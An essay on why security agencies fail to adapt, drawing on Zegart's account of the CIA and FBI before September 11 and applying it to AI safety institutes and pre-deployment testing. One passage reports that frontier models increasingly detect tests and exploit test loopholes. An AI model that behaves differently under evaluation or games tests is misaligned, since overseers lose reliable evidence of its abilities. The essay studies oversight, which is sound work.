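# Why security agencies fail to adapt to new threats, and what that means for AI oversight bodies

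## What adaptation failure is, and what AI oversight bodies do

Adaptation failure means that an agency changes more slowly than the threat it faces, even if it changes a good deal. The political scientist Amy Zegart developed the idea in *Spying Blind* (2007) to explain why the US Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) and Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) were badly prepared for terrorism before September 11, 2001, even though senior people in both had warned about it for years.

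The problem predates that case and has occurred in other countries too. Typically, an attack surprises a government, and an inquiry finds that there had been warnings. The government reorganizes, attention shifts elsewhere, and some years later it is surprised again. We call this sequence the reform cycle.

Since 2023, the same worry has extended to AI oversight. Several governments have created small technical bodies to test frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time, whose abilities may change greatly within months. These bodies are young, and most have little power. Whether they can keep pace depends partly on AI and partly on how agencies adapt, and there is a long record of how agencies have done so or failed to.

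### Adaptation as a relative speed

Agency heads under criticism can usually list the changes they have made. After September 11, George Tenet, who ran the CIA, and Louis Freeh, who had run the FBI until that summer, gave investigators long accounts of what they had done about terrorism in the 1990s. They described new units, plans and training, and closer work with foreign services. Direct US spending on counterterrorism had roughly quintupled. Zegart does not dispute these changes, but she argues that a list of changes, however long, doesn't show whether an agency has adapted until someone compares it with the changes in the outside world.

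By Zegart's definition, an organization adapts when it makes a large change, or many small ones that add up to a new way of working, and the result fits its surroundings better. When her university department switched its mailing labels, the change was too small to count as adaptation, but launching a new graduate degree would have counted. To improve its fit, an organization has to keep up with the rate of change around it. One former intelligence official complained to Zegart that the agencies were moving at half the speed of Moore's Law, the rule of thumb that computer chips double in density about every two years, while the world moved at the full speed. At those rates, an agency's director could truthfully report that its capacity had quadrupled in eight years, even though the agency was falling behind a world that had grown sixteenfold.

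Hindsight makes this hard to judge fairly, because after a disaster every old weakness looks obvious. Zegart's answer is to ask what officials knew and wanted beforehand:

1. Did senior officials and policymakers recognize how grave the threat was, and if so, when?
2. Did they understand that the threat required their agencies to change?
3. How far did they achieve the changes that they themselves thought necessary?

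For the CIA and the FBI, she answers yes to the first two questions and "not very much" to the third. Her evidence from before the attacks includes the threat assessments that the director of central intelligence gave Congress each year from 1994, speeches and policy reviews, and a dozen unclassified studies of intelligence and counterterrorism. Most of the studies' recommendations led to no action.

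The order of the questions matters. If officials never saw the danger, the agency failed at intelligence, and it would be odd to blame them for not reorganizing to meet it. If they saw the danger but thought the agency was fine as it was, they failed at diagnosis. Adaptation failure, in Zegart's strict sense, occurs only when officials saw the danger and recognized that the agency had to change, but it didn't.

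The third test is the weakest. It judges an agency by what reformers wanted, and reformers can be wrong. An agency can formally adopt a recommendation without changing anything in practice, and, as Zegart concedes, a count of recommendations misses whatever an agency did on its own initiative. Richard Betts, a political scientist at Columbia University whom Zegart quotes, wrote shortly after September 11 that even the best intelligence systems will have big failures. If so, a disaster does not prove that an agency failed to adapt, since an agency could fully pass all three tests and still suffer one.

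### Zegart's model of the causes

Zegart thinks most accounts of September 11 get the causes wrong by blaming individuals, such as a president, the head of the CIA or a national security adviser. She allows that leaders sometimes matter, but thinks training, procedures, culture and structure often matter more. Her example is the FBI's computers. Robert Mueller had been the bureau's director for one week when the attacks came. He had the backing of Congress and the White House, a good reputation inside the bureau and a strong sense of urgency, and he made information technology a top priority. But in February 2005 he had to tell Congress that the new electronic case file system was two years late, had cost $170 million and did not work.

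Her model starts from three ways an agency can change. The agency can reform itself, the president or other executive branch officials can change it by order, or Congress can pass a law, which the president must normally sign. Each route has its own obstacle.

**Reform from inside** is difficult because of how organizations work. Part of the reason is bounded rationality, which means that leaders have limited information, time and attention, so they settle for what seems good enough. When the Soviet Union collapsed, nobody could be sure what the next main threat would be. The CIA spent the early 1990s cutting costs without much thought for emerging threats, and the FBI held on to its traditional work of fighting crime. These choices were understandable, but they led the agencies in the wrong direction.

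Another difficulty is structural secrecy. Any large organization divides its work among specialized units, and this division keeps each unit, and the leadership, from seeing what the others know, even when nothing is classified. Managers try to fix this with standard reports and computer systems. But standard reports have no place for information nobody expected, so they filter out what would have shown a need to change. The FBI had fifty-six fairly independent field offices, which worked well for local crime but made it hard to notice that clues in different cities were connected.

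Organizations also face the liability of time, as their routines, norms and vested interests harden with age. People who work together for years come to see things alike and grow hostile to those who don't, and newcomers learn the established ways. Few of the resulting habits were stupid when they began, but they can outlast the reasons for them. Until the mid-1990s, US customs forms still asked arriving ships how many cannons they carried, and federal law required the Agriculture Department to keep its field offices within a day's ride on horseback of everywhere in the country.

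**Reform by the executive** depends on presidents, who have stronger incentives to work on other things. They would like agencies to work well, since voters hold them responsible for nearly everything. But they have little time, limited political capital and few formal powers, and fixing the CIA's personnel system wins few votes. According to Zegart, no president attempted a major reform of US intelligence between the founding of the CIA in 1947 and the attacks of 2001.

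Officials in the agencies have more at stake and resist harder. Security agencies work on overlapping problems, so when one gains authority, another usually loses it. The Environmental Protection Agency, by contrast, has no reason to care how the Social Security Administration is organized. Each security agency that defends its independence is acting sensibly from its own point of view, but together they form a system that no one can direct as a whole and that hardly anybody would have chosen.

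**Reform by statute** depends on legislators, and self-interest discourages them from pursuing it too. Intelligence reform brings their constituents nothing. After a scandal, members of Congress gain more from holding hearings than from fixing the problems the hearings reveal. Congress also tends to prefer many agencies to one strong agency, because each agency gives some committee something to oversee. Throughout the 1990s, the intelligence committees kept term limits for their members, although several commissions had warned that the limits prevented anyone from becoming an expert.

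Zegart also points to the fragmentation of American government. A bill must win majorities in committees and in both houses, and opponents can block or weaken it at any stage. An agency's deepest faults are the hardest to fix because fixing them usually requires legislation, and larger changes give more people a reason to oppose them.

Zegart argues that weaknesses in the agencies' structure, culture and incentives survived the 1990s, and that as a result the CIA and the FBI had few chances to disrupt the plot and were likely to miss those they got.

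Zegart's model cannot explain why an agency adapts at one time and fails at another, or why one agency adapts better than another, because the causes it identifies are permanent. She calls them "enduring realities" and expected them to keep preventing reform after 2001 much as they had before. The model is also partly specific to the United States. Britain and Israel have cabinets that normally command a majority in parliament, so a fragmented legislature should be much less of an obstacle there. If agencies in such countries fail in the same way, the causes inside organizations probably matter more.

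### Why agencies find change harder than firms do

Firms are bad at adapting too. Many fail within a few years, and population ecology, a well-known school in organization theory, holds that individual firms seldom change much. On this view, industries improve because new firms replace old ones. For example, a restaurant with an outdated menu closes, and a different restaurant takes its place.

Government agencies rarely close, so they lack the fear of closure that might push a firm to change. They also aren't replaced by better competitors, which is how an industry can improve even when none of its existing firms change. The Internal Revenue Service, for example, has no rival that could take over tax collection.

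Some political scientists, including Mathew McCubbins and Barry Weingast, have argued instead that agencies respond readily to Congress because officials know it has power over their agencies' survival. Zegart thinks that power means little when hardly anyone expects Congress to use it. She cites a House Intelligence Committee report on the 2005 budget, which described years of trying to "convince, suggest, urge, entice, cajole, and pressure" the CIA into changing how it ran human spies. A committee with real power over the agency's survival would not have had to try so many approaches.

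Agencies are also designed partly by their opponents. A company's founders want it to succeed, but an agency's design is a political compromise, and its opponents may use their say in it to burden the agency with rules from the first day. Political scientists call this the politics of structure.

The last difference is that agency managers have less freedom than managers at firms. A manager at Coca-Cola knows that the job is to sell soda, while the US Forest Service has to both help harvest timber and protect public land. Firms can raise money from many investors, but an agency has to go back to the same legislature. Agencies are also slow to hire and fire. One intelligence official told Zegart that every manager spent half their time on the 3 percent of staff who should not have been there. There are decent reasons for much of this. Citizens want every post office to treat everyone by the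 same rules, and an organization built for that consistency will find it hard to change how it works.

This comparison is awkward for AI oversight bodies because the outside world they must keep up with consists largely of companies, which have the advantages that the bodies lack.

### What an AI safety institute is

An AI safety institute is a government body that tests advanced AI models and studies their risks, usually without power to regulate. The British and American governments announced the first two in November 2023, around a summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park in England, and Japan followed in February 2024. In *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes*, Araujo, Fort and Guest (2024) found that all three were part of government, consisted mainly of technical specialists, and dealt only with the safety of advanced AI. The institutes mainly tested models, but they also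 did research, wrote or contributed to technical standards, and cooperated with companies and with each other.

The names have since changed. The British body became the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The American one, which is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the Commerce Department, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. The Trump administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general. The institutes' international network has also dropped "safety" from its title, but "AI safety institute" is still the usual name for this type of body.

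These organizations are small. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) estimated that probably only a few hundred people worldwide evaluated frontier AI for safety full-time in government institutes and specialized nonprofits.

The institutes benefited from being small and lacking power. Araujo and colleagues argued that they could move quickly because they did not distribute budgets, administer benefits or punish companies, and so avoided much of the procedure that comes with those duties. The researchers also thought the focus on technical work may have helped the British and American institutes recruit some of the field's best-known people. In Zegart's terms, the institutes' founders avoided several of the handicaps of an ordinary agency. The institutes are also too young for the liability of time to have done much harm. But these same traits left them dependent on the companies, and the same researchers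 reported that critics worried the institutes could lose their impartiality through close relations with industry.

### How pre-deployment testing works

Pre-deployment testing means testing a model before its developer releases it. The developer gives the testers access under an agreement. It often supplies a version with weakened safeguards or none, according to NIST's May 2026 announcement, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. By then, the US center had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on models that were still unreleased. Safeguards are removed because a refusal to discuss a dangerous subject doesn't show how much the model knows about it, and somebody may later find a way around the refusal.

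UK AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* describes the British institute's methods during its first year. The cheapest method is a large set of questions, with the answers graded by another AI model against a key written by experts. Testers can also give the model software tools and a task with many steps, such as breaking into a practice computer system to find a hidden piece of text. In red teaming, specialists spend time with the model and try to get harmful help out of it. The slowest method is an uplift study, which compares how well people do a task with the model's help and with an alternative such as an ordinary internet search. Uplift studies come closest to answering the question a government cares about, but the method is still being developed. NIST is accepting comments on draft guidance for such studies until February 22, 2027.

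Before running any of these tests, evaluators must try to get the model's best performance by varying the instructions, adding tools or training it further. If they do this badly, the results will be too low and falsely reassuring.

Because time is short, the institute planned to test models in tiers. Automated tests would take a few days, or one to two weeks with checking and reporting. A worrying result would lead to one or two weeks of partly manual work, and a serious one to several weeks of expert red teaming and perhaps an uplift study. The first two tiers could take up two to four weeks of the thirty-day review window in a US executive order of June 2026, so time would run out for the models that needed the longest examination.

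UK AISI also warned that the science was too young for a test to certify a model as safe. Later evidence supports that caution. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the second *International AI Safety Report*, concluded that reliable testing before release had become harder, because models more often distinguish a test from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) cites detection rates of up to 80 percent. Intelligence agencies have always dealt with spies and armies that hide things from them, but it is more unusual for a product inspector to face a product that behaves differently under inspection, although some diesel cars did so in emissions tests.

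### Neither a regulator nor an intelligence agency

An act of the legislature establishes a regulator and sets its duties and powers. The regulator can demand information, forbid a product and punish a firm. AI safety institutes of the original type have none of these powers. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) notes that they cannot impose sanctions or compel a company to pause a release, and the June 2026 order did not change that in the United States. The order lets companies offer the government early access to their models, but Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) reported that officials gained no authority to approve or block a launch. The main exception is the European AI Office, which tests models much as an institute would but also enforces the European Union's AI law.

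How much the lack of legal power matters is debatable. Araujo and colleagues suggested that companies cooperate partly because they expect harsher rules if they refuse, which would give an institute some leverage. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* is more pessimistic about the British case and argues that the companies can withdraw at any time, leaving the institute with no recourse. Both may be right, since the leverage lasts only as long as the threat of legislation is credible.

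Like an intelligence agency, a safety institute mainly produces warnings and depends on someone else to act on them. But an intelligence agency mostly studies people who do not want it to learn anything, and it collects in secret, while a safety institute mostly studies a product that the owner has handed over. The US center also does some work that resembles intelligence. According to NIST's page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the center will assess adversaries' AI systems, including for possible hidden backdoors, and coordinate with the intelligence agencies. In July 2026 it joined the British institute in testing the hacking abilities of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) gives the release date as July 16, with the model's weights due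 for publication by July 27. Once weights are public, anyone can copy and run the model and no government can call it back, so a useful warning had to come within those eleven days.

AI differs from terrorism on Zegart's first test. By 1998, officials could point to bombed embassies as evidence of the threat. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which AI abilities grow quickly but proof of harm arrives slowly, so a government may act too early and entrench measures that do not work, or wait and leave the public exposed. Because the size of the danger is still disputed, it is harder to conclude that an agency has adapted too slowly to AI than it was for Zegart to reach that conclusion about terrorism in 2001.

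### Which cases can test the model

A useful historical case needs a surprise, an inquiry that opened the files, and a reform whose later history is known. Pearl Harbor, September 11, and the 1973 Yom Kippur attack on Israel by Egypt and Syria all qualify. The Hamas attack of October 2023 tested Israeli military intelligence again, fifty years after the first reform. Israel has a parliamentary government, unlike the United States, so including it also helps to separate the possible causes of failure.

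Studying only disasters would show little about why agencies fail to adapt. Even if every agency that failed had specialized units and old habits, agencies that succeeded may have had them too. Zegart ran into this problem when she planned to compare agencies that adapted well to the end of the Cold War with agencies that adapted badly. The officials she asked all told her that none had done particularly well. The US military task force that fought al Qaeda in Iraq between 2003 and 2008 provides the contrast she lacked, because it began with many of the same handicaps but changed during the war.

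The main AI oversight arrangements differ in the features that should matter according to the model. The US center and the British institute rely largely on agreements with companies, under two different systems of government. The European AI Office has statutory backing. Some outside evaluators now work inside AI companies, much as bank supervisors station resident examiners permanently in large banks. This puts the evaluators closer to both the changing technology and the people they are supposed to judge.

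## The CIA and the FBI before September 11, 2001

On September 11, 2001, nineteen members of al Qaeda, Osama bin Laden's terrorist network, hijacked four airliners and flew three of them into the World Trade Center and the Pentagon. Two official investigations, a Joint Inquiry by the House and Senate intelligence committees and then the 9/11 Commission, established in detail what the CIA and the FBI had known and where they had gone wrong. People still disagree about the causes. Zegart blames the agencies' failure to adapt. Others blame particular leaders or bad policy, and some think such surprises will occasionally happen whatever governments do.

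### How much officials knew

Officials saw the terrorist threat early and spoke about it publicly. The director of central intelligence, who ran the CIA and nominally oversaw the other intelligence agencies, told Congress every year from 1994 that terrorism was a significant danger. By 1998 the director ranked it among the most serious threats, and in February 2001 George Tenet, then the director, called it the greatest single threat to US security.

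The turning point was 1998. In February, bin Laden publicly urged attacks on Americans anywhere in the world. In August, his followers bombed the US embassies in Kenya and Tanzania and killed 224 people. In December, Tenet wrote in a memo about bin Laden, "We are at war," and said he wanted "no resources or people spared." The FBI's leaders had already made terrorism and other national security threats their top priority for the first time, in the bureau's strategic plan in May. The lowest priority was crimes against individuals and property, which took up most of the bureau's resources.

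Presidents heard the warnings too. Bill Clinton mentioned terrorism in every State of the Union address from 1994. During his 2000 campaign, George W. Bush had a four-hour intelligence briefing, including an hour on terrorism. The CIA officer who gave that part recalled telling him that Americans would die from terrorism in the next four years.

The response was less consistent further down. Only a few agency heads received Tenet's memo. The director of the National Security Agency, which intercepts communications, thought it applied only to the CIA, while CIA officials thought it was meant for other agencies. When Richard Clarke, the White House counterterrorism coordinator, visited several FBI field offices in 2000 and asked what they were doing about al Qaeda, he got blank looks.

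The agencies' joint estimates, meant to give their best collective judgment on a big question, also dwindled. In 1995, analysts predicted attacks inside the United States and listed the White House, the Capitol, Wall Street and civil aviation among the possible targets. Their 1997 update had three sentences about bin Laden in six pages and didn't mention al Qaeda. The agencies wrote no further estimate on foreign terrorism before the attacks. Zegart's conclusion that officials recognized the threat is therefore right about the people at the top, but much less certain about the organizations under them.

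### The 340 recommendations

To answer her other two questions, about the need for change and how much of it officials achieved, Zegart cataloged reform proposals. She looked for major unclassified studies issued between January 1991 and September 2001 on the CIA, the FBI, US intelligence as a whole or counterterrorism. The Joint Inquiry's staff had already listed fourteen studies. She dropped three because their reports were classified, two because they came out after the attacks, and two because they dealt with agencies outside her subject. She found five more through a reference book and interviews, which made twelve.

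The twelve studies contained a total of 559 recommendations. Zegart left out 20 that proposed no definite action or dealt narrowly with saving money, and 25 whose outcome she could not establish after asking three sources. That left 514, of which 340 concerned intelligence.

She then read government documents and, between June 2003 and January 2005, interviewed people who had worked on the studies or in the agencies affected. At least two sources rated each recommendation, and when they disagreed she used the more generous rating. The results for the 340 were as follows:

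| Outcome before the attacks | Recommendations | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Fully implemented | 35 | 10% |
| Partly implemented | 30 | 9% |
| Implemented to an unknown extent | 7 | 2% |
| No action | 268 | 79% |

Some of the 35 successes were minor, such as proposals to keep studying a problem.

The studies largely agreed about what was wrong. Of their recommendations, 106 concerned personnel and information sharing, 94 concerned poor coordination between agencies, 56 concerned weak priorities, and 31 concerned the recruitment of spies. Together these made up 84 percent of the total. After the attacks, the Joint Inquiry and the 9/11 Commission found the same four weaknesses. Zegart takes this as a sign that the earlier studies were right, although the Joint Inquiry's staff knew those studies well and may have been inclined to look for the same problems.

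The catalog's great strength is that its items were not chosen in hindsight. Lack of time is also a poor excuse for not acting on most of them, because 281 of the 340 recommendations were at least three years old on September 11, judging by the dates of the reports.

But the 79 percent figure is easy to misread because it counts every recommendation equally, whether it would have rebuilt the whole system or changed a form. Most of the recommendations, 227, came from general studies of intelligence rather than studies of terrorism or law enforcement. Some conflicted, with nine of the twelve studies recommending more aggressive human spying and one recommending less. Many also depended on Congress or the president. Zegart identifies only 23 that the CIA could have carried out entirely by itself. The agency took no action on 21 of them, which is clearer evidence about the CIA itself than the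 268, though it covers far fewer recommendations.

Zegart also has no comparable figure for another decade or another part of government. If officials ignore most commission recommendations on any subject, the 79 percent figure may reflect how they treat commissions in general more than a problem specific to the CIA.

Reformers can also be wrong. Rovner, Long and Zegart (2006) debated the value of intelligence reform in *How Intelligent Is Intelligence Reform?*, published in *International Security*. The tally omits the CIA's three most useful steps of the mid-1990s because none of the studies had proposed them. Those steps were a special unit to track bin Laden, an exchange of senior officials with the FBI, and closer ties with foreign services.

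### Staff, training and money

Congress and the White House cut intelligence budgets every year from 1991 to 1996, and the CIA's workforce shrank by a quarter. The agency shed these jobs through retirements and resignations, so it had little control over which skills it lost. In 1995, its clandestine service, which recruits foreign spies, trained only 25 new officers. Zegart estimates that human spying cost about $1.6 billion in 1997, slightly more than building and launching one spy satellite. According to Robert Baer, a former clandestine officer, the CIA had no case officers who spoke Pashto, a main language of Afghanistan, even after the embassy bombings.

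These cuts were imposed from outside and made it hard for the CIA to expand, but the agency also struggled to reassign the people it still had. The bin Laden unit began in 1996 with about a dozen mostly junior staff, and nobody from the clandestine service wanted to run it. On September 11, nearly three years after Tenet declared war on al Qaeda, five analysts were working on the group full-time.

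Career incentives explain a good part of this. Managers judged analysts by how many reports they wrote, and a short item in the president's daily briefing counted for more than a long study. The Counterterrorist Center, where the CIA was supposed to do its long-range analysis of terrorism, was part of the clandestine service, among people who distrusted analysts. Ambitious analysts stayed away, and the analysts who did join had on average half the experience of their colleagues elsewhere. Tenet saw the problem and set up a ten-person branch for strategic assessments, but its chief didn't start work until September 10, 2001.

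Tenet was even less successful outside his own agency. He ordered that intelligence officers serve in another agency before being promoted to the senior ranks. At one defense agency, only 3 percent of the candidates had done so, and an official there told Zegart that they ignored the order because nothing would happen to them if they did. Tenet also introduced a common security badge. One National Security Agency employee, who said he worked for his agency and not for the intelligence community, superglued the laminate back onto his old badge and refused to give it up until guards stopped him in the lobby.

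The FBI's problem was different, because counterterrorism conflicted with its main job of investigating crimes. Criminal investigators work backward from a crime, take one case at a time and guard the evidence for trial, whereas preventing an attack requires them to look ahead, compare cases and share what they find. According to a former official, when Louis Freeh, then the FBI's director, told the heads of field offices to be more proactive, one asked whether he would now be evaluated in Cleveland on "white-collar crime that doesn't take place."

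The FBI's counterterrorism budget tripled during Freeh's eight years as director, and the number of agents on terrorism cases doubled. But spending stopped growing in 1998, just when terrorism officially became a top priority, and stayed flat after that. In 2001, about 1,300 of the bureau's 21,000 employees, or 6 percent, were field agents working on terrorism. New agents spent 28 of their 680 training hours on counterterrorism and counterintelligence combined.

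The bureau's rewards hardly changed either. Zegart reviewed the citations for the 92 FBI officials who won the government's highest civil service award between 1992 and 2001. Fifty-four won for criminal work, and 14 for counterterrorism or counterintelligence. Analysts could not rise to senior posts, and some answered phones and emptied the trash. An internal study in 2002 found that two-thirds of the analysts were unqualified for their jobs.

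The FBI's tools were also poor. Half of its records, about six billion pages, were still on paper. In some of its electronic case files, an agent could search for "flight" or "schools" but not "flight schools," a kind of search the CIA had been able to run since 1985.

The best evidence that insiders knew all this comes from the FBI's counterterrorism chief, Dale Watson. In 2000, he began a program to bring all fifty-six field offices up to an adequate standard by 2005, and graded each one green, yellow or red. Days before the attacks, he gave the new director, Robert Mueller, a report in which every office was red.

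### Khalid al-Mihdhar and the watch list

To show that these weaknesses did harm, Zegart follows particular clues through the two agencies. The most important clue concerns Khalid al-Mihdhar, one of the hijackers of the plane that hit the Pentagon.

In early January 2000, the CIA watched al Qaeda members meet in Malaysia. Officers photographed al-Mihdhar and learned his full name and passport number, and that he held a visa for repeated entry to the United States. They thought the meeting important enough to send regular updates to Tenet, Freeh and the national security adviser, Samuel Berger. On January 8, al-Mihdhar and two others flew to Bangkok. The CIA's urgent requests for help reached Bangkok after the men had landed and disappeared.

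Each CIA field office covered a territory, so the Kuala Lumpur office handled the men while they were in Malaysia, and the Bangkok office took over once it knew they were in Thailand. Nobody was in charge of the handover or of finding the men again afterward. Five days later, the head of the bin Laden unit still believed they were under surveillance in Kuala Lumpur and told his superiors so. Soon afterward, al-Mihdhar and one of his companions, Nawaf al-Hazmi, flew to the United States and settled in California.

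The CIA could still have put al-Mihdhar on the State Department's watch list, which would have denied him entry, or told the FBI about him. It had three clear occasions to do so:

1. In January 2000, it knew his name and knew about the visa.
2. In March 2000, it learned al-Hazmi's full name and that he had already entered the United States.
3. In January 2001, it learned that the third man from the Bangkok flight had been a key figure in the bombing of the USS *Cole*, which had killed seventeen American sailors three months earlier. Al-Mihdhar was outside the country at that point, and a listing might have kept him out.

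The CIA did not list the two men until August 23, 2001, nineteen days before the attacks.

Zegart's simplest explanation is habit. During the Cold War, the CIA had seldom needed to keep foreign terrorists out of the country, so it had no training program or settled routine for doing so. One employee told congressional investigators that it was "not incumbent" even on the bin Laden unit to put such people on the watchlist. The CIA did have some written guidance, dated December 1999, only a month before the Malaysia meeting. This slightly weakens her explanation, because somebody had noticed the gap, but it also shows that written guidance achieves little unless someone builds a procedure around it.

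CIA staff did not share the same information with the FBI on four other occasions. In January 2000, a CIA employee discussed al-Mihdhar with two FBI officials but did not mention the visa. In May 2001, a CIA officer on assignment at the FBI reviewed old cables, found the visa and al-Hazmi's arrival, and concluded that "something bad was definitely up," but did not tell his FBI colleagues. That month and again in June, a CIA analyst showed FBI staff a photograph of al-Mihdhar without explaining why the agency had been following him. At the June meeting, a New York agent asked why and got no answer.

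Neither man tried very hard to hide. In San Diego, al-Hazmi was in the telephone directory, al-Mihdhar had a California identity card in his real name, and both were in frequent contact with an FBI informant. Al-Hazmi was probably second-in-command of the operation, and between May and July 2001 he met members of at least three of the four hijacking teams. An FBI agent who had listed him as a suspect in 2000 would have had a good chance of finding him, and perhaps the others through him. But the FBI might not have made that effort, given how it handled its own clues.

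### Three leads in three field offices

In the summer of 2001, three FBI field offices each came across part of the plot, but the agents in each office knew nothing about what the others had found.

The first was in Phoenix, where on July 10 a special agent named Kenneth Williams sent a memo to six officials at headquarters and two agents in New York. He had noticed a number of Islamist extremists enrolling in Arizona flight schools and suspected that bin Laden was sending students to the United States to learn to fly. He proposed that the bureau make a list of such schools, consider getting visa data on their foreign students and discuss the idea with other intelligence agencies. The bureau did none of this. Headquarters passed the memo to one other field office, Portland, because it touched on a local case there. Williams had expected it to go to "the bottom of the pile," since the bureau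 valued long-range analysis of terrorism least.

The memo's main suspect turned out to be an associate of Hani Hanjour, another of the hijackers. Williams opened an investigation of him, but the bureau soon closed it because the man was abroad. He later came back, but the bureau had no arrangement with the border agencies for finding out when a suspect returned.

On August 15, a flight school employee in Minneapolis reported a student, Zacarias Moussaoui, who had paid more than $6,000 in cash to train on a Boeing 747 simulator although he had no pilot's license. Field agents interviewed him and concluded that he and others were probably planning to seize an aircraft. They arrested him quickly, as criminal investigators would, and so lost the chance to see whom he met. They then spent four weeks seeking a warrant to search his belongings under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which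 officials in both Minneapolis and Washington misunderstood. After the attacks, investigators searched the belongings and found evidence that tied him to one of the plot's main planners.

Tenet, at the CIA, received a briefing about the arrest, headed "Islamic Extremist Learns to Fly", and did nothing because he regarded it as an FBI case. Thomas Pickard, the FBI's acting director, heard about the arrest only after September 11, although his own agents had made it.

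The FBI's New York office did not begin looking for al-Mihdhar and al-Hazmi until late August 2001. The analyst who requested the search thought it urgent enough to telephone New York before finishing the paperwork, yet she marked it "routine," the lowest grade. The job went to an agent just out of his first year who had never led an intelligence investigation. He checked Marriott hotels in New York. Nobody asked the San Diego office, whose informant knew both men, or the bureau's financial crime unit, which could have traced their bank accounts and credit cards. On the night of September 11, a New York agent gave al-Mihdhar's name to the bureau's information center and had his San Diego address within hours. Getting the address earlier may not have helped much, since al-Hazmi, at least, had turned up in Virginia by the spring of 2001 and agents might have found neither man in San Diego.

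The agents could have made the search a criminal investigation, with more people and a higher priority. The analyst, her supervisor and an FBI legal expert all wrongly believed that this was forbidden by "the wall", a set of laws and internal guidelines on sharing information between intelligence and criminal cases. Zegart blames an FBI culture that protected information for use in court. But the caution also came partly from the Justice Department, which had issued guidelines in 1995 that went further than the law required, as the deputy attorney general at the time admitted.

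The three episodes are a fair example of structural secrecy, which does not require anyone to conceal anything. Each office worked its own case, as the bureau had taught it to, and hardly anyone at headquarters had the job of comparing the cases.

### What the 23 missed opportunities prove

Zegart counts 23 occasions on which the agencies might have disrupted the plot, 11 for the CIA and 12 for the FBI. The CIA's are the lost trail in Bangkok, three failures to use the watch list, four failures to tell the FBI, and three occasions when analysts did not connect the information they had. One of those three was the briefing Bush received on August 6, 2001, titled "Bin Ladin Determined to Strike in U.S." It left out al-Mihdhar's visa and al-Hazmi's arrival, and it implied that the FBI had the domestic threat under control. The FBI's occasions include the New York search, two failures over the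 Phoenix memo and two over Moussaoui. On the other seven, in July and August, officials heard of a heightened threat or a new lead and did not ask the field offices what they knew.

She emphasizes that the agencies missed all of them. She argues that the CIA's 100 percent failure rate suggests something fundamental was broken.

This argument is weaker than it looks. The list of 23 exists only because the attacks happened, so every chance on it must have failed. A fair success rate would also include the plots that the agencies stopped, such as the 1993 plan to blow up New York landmarks. The 23 chances also overlap. Al-Mihdhar and al-Hazmi account for most of the CIA's entries and two of the FBI's, and Moussaoui's arrest appears on both lists. It may be more accurate to speak of three or four leads that the agencies mishandled repeatedly.

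Still, carelessness alone does not easily explain why different people in different offices made much the same mistake, failing to pass on a name, over twenty months. They usually thought they were doing their jobs properly.

### Whether surprise was inevitable

Much evidence supports Richard Betts's view that even the best intelligence systems will have big failures. According to Zegart's own book, each of the National Security Agency's listening posts intercepted about two million messages an hour, and the agency processed less than 1 percent of what it collected. Watson, the FBI's counterterrorism chief, recalled threats against malls, power plants and individuals arriving every day. He said it was easy afterward to pick out the right red flag "in the ocean of red flags." The most useful secrets were also the best protected, because family ties and shared wartime experience bound bin Laden's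 inner circle together and most al Qaeda members knew nothing of the major plots.

Zegart accepts that no system can prevent every failure, but she argues that the CIA had already done the hard part. In the Malaysia case, its officers picked out the right men, believed they were dangerous and told the heads of both agencies. As she puts it, the signal "was found and then lost." That seems right about al-Mihdhar, and largely right about Moussaoui, whose arresting agents guessed what he was planning. It applies less well to the Phoenix memo, which was an intelligent hunch about no specific plot, or to the general warnings of that summer, most of which pointed to attacks overseas.

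Betts and Zegart also address slightly different questions. Betts considers what any intelligence system can achieve over the long run, while Zegart asks whether the CIA and the FBI were as good as they could have been. Both can be right, since this particular surprise may have been avoidable even if surprise in general is inevitable.

### Leadership and the Millennium plot

Richard Clarke, who served both Clinton and Bush, thought the difference was who was paying attention. His best evidence is from December 1999, when intelligence agencies expected five to fifteen attacks on American targets around the New Year. Berger met with top officials at the White House every day for a month, and each of them then pushed their own agency to act. The attacks did not come. The 9/11 Commission called this the one period when the whole government seemed to act together against terrorism, and it found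 no similar push in the summer of 2001. Clarke argued that if Condoleezza Rice, Bush's national security adviser, had held daily meetings as Berger did, the names that lower-level FBI staff already had would have come out.

Zegart replies by looking at how the best-known Millennium plot failed. On December 14, 1999, Ahmed Ressam drove off a ferry from Canada into Washington State with explosives hidden in his car, on his way to bomb Los Angeles International Airport. Customs inspector Diana Dean thought he looked fidgety and pulled him over for a second inspection. He panicked and ran. Dean later said she had received no warning to look for terrorists and had relied on her training and experience. Customs records confirm that the agency was not on heightened alert. The Clinton administration's own review attributed the success to luck and an experienced junior officer.

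The White House meetings therefore did not catch Ressam, but attention from senior officials may well have helped investigators move quickly once they had a lead. Clarke wrote that the arrest led them to a cell in Montreal and then to apparent cells in Boston and New York. The case also involved a good deal of luck, so it fits Betts's argument at least as well as Zegart's.

The dates of the Malaysia meeting are a harder problem for Clarke's argument. The CIA lost al-Mihdhar on January 8, 2000, in the middle of the period when senior officials were paying the closest attention. Berger, Freeh and Tenet were all receiving reports about him. If high-level attention were enough, the system should have worked then. There was also some pressure from senior officials in 2001. In July, Pickard spoke to the heads of all the FBI's field offices about the increased threat and asked them to have their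 evidence teams ready to investigate an attack. Most field staff later said they had felt no particular urgency. Pickard was asking for what the FBI knew how to do, although one could also call that poor leadership.

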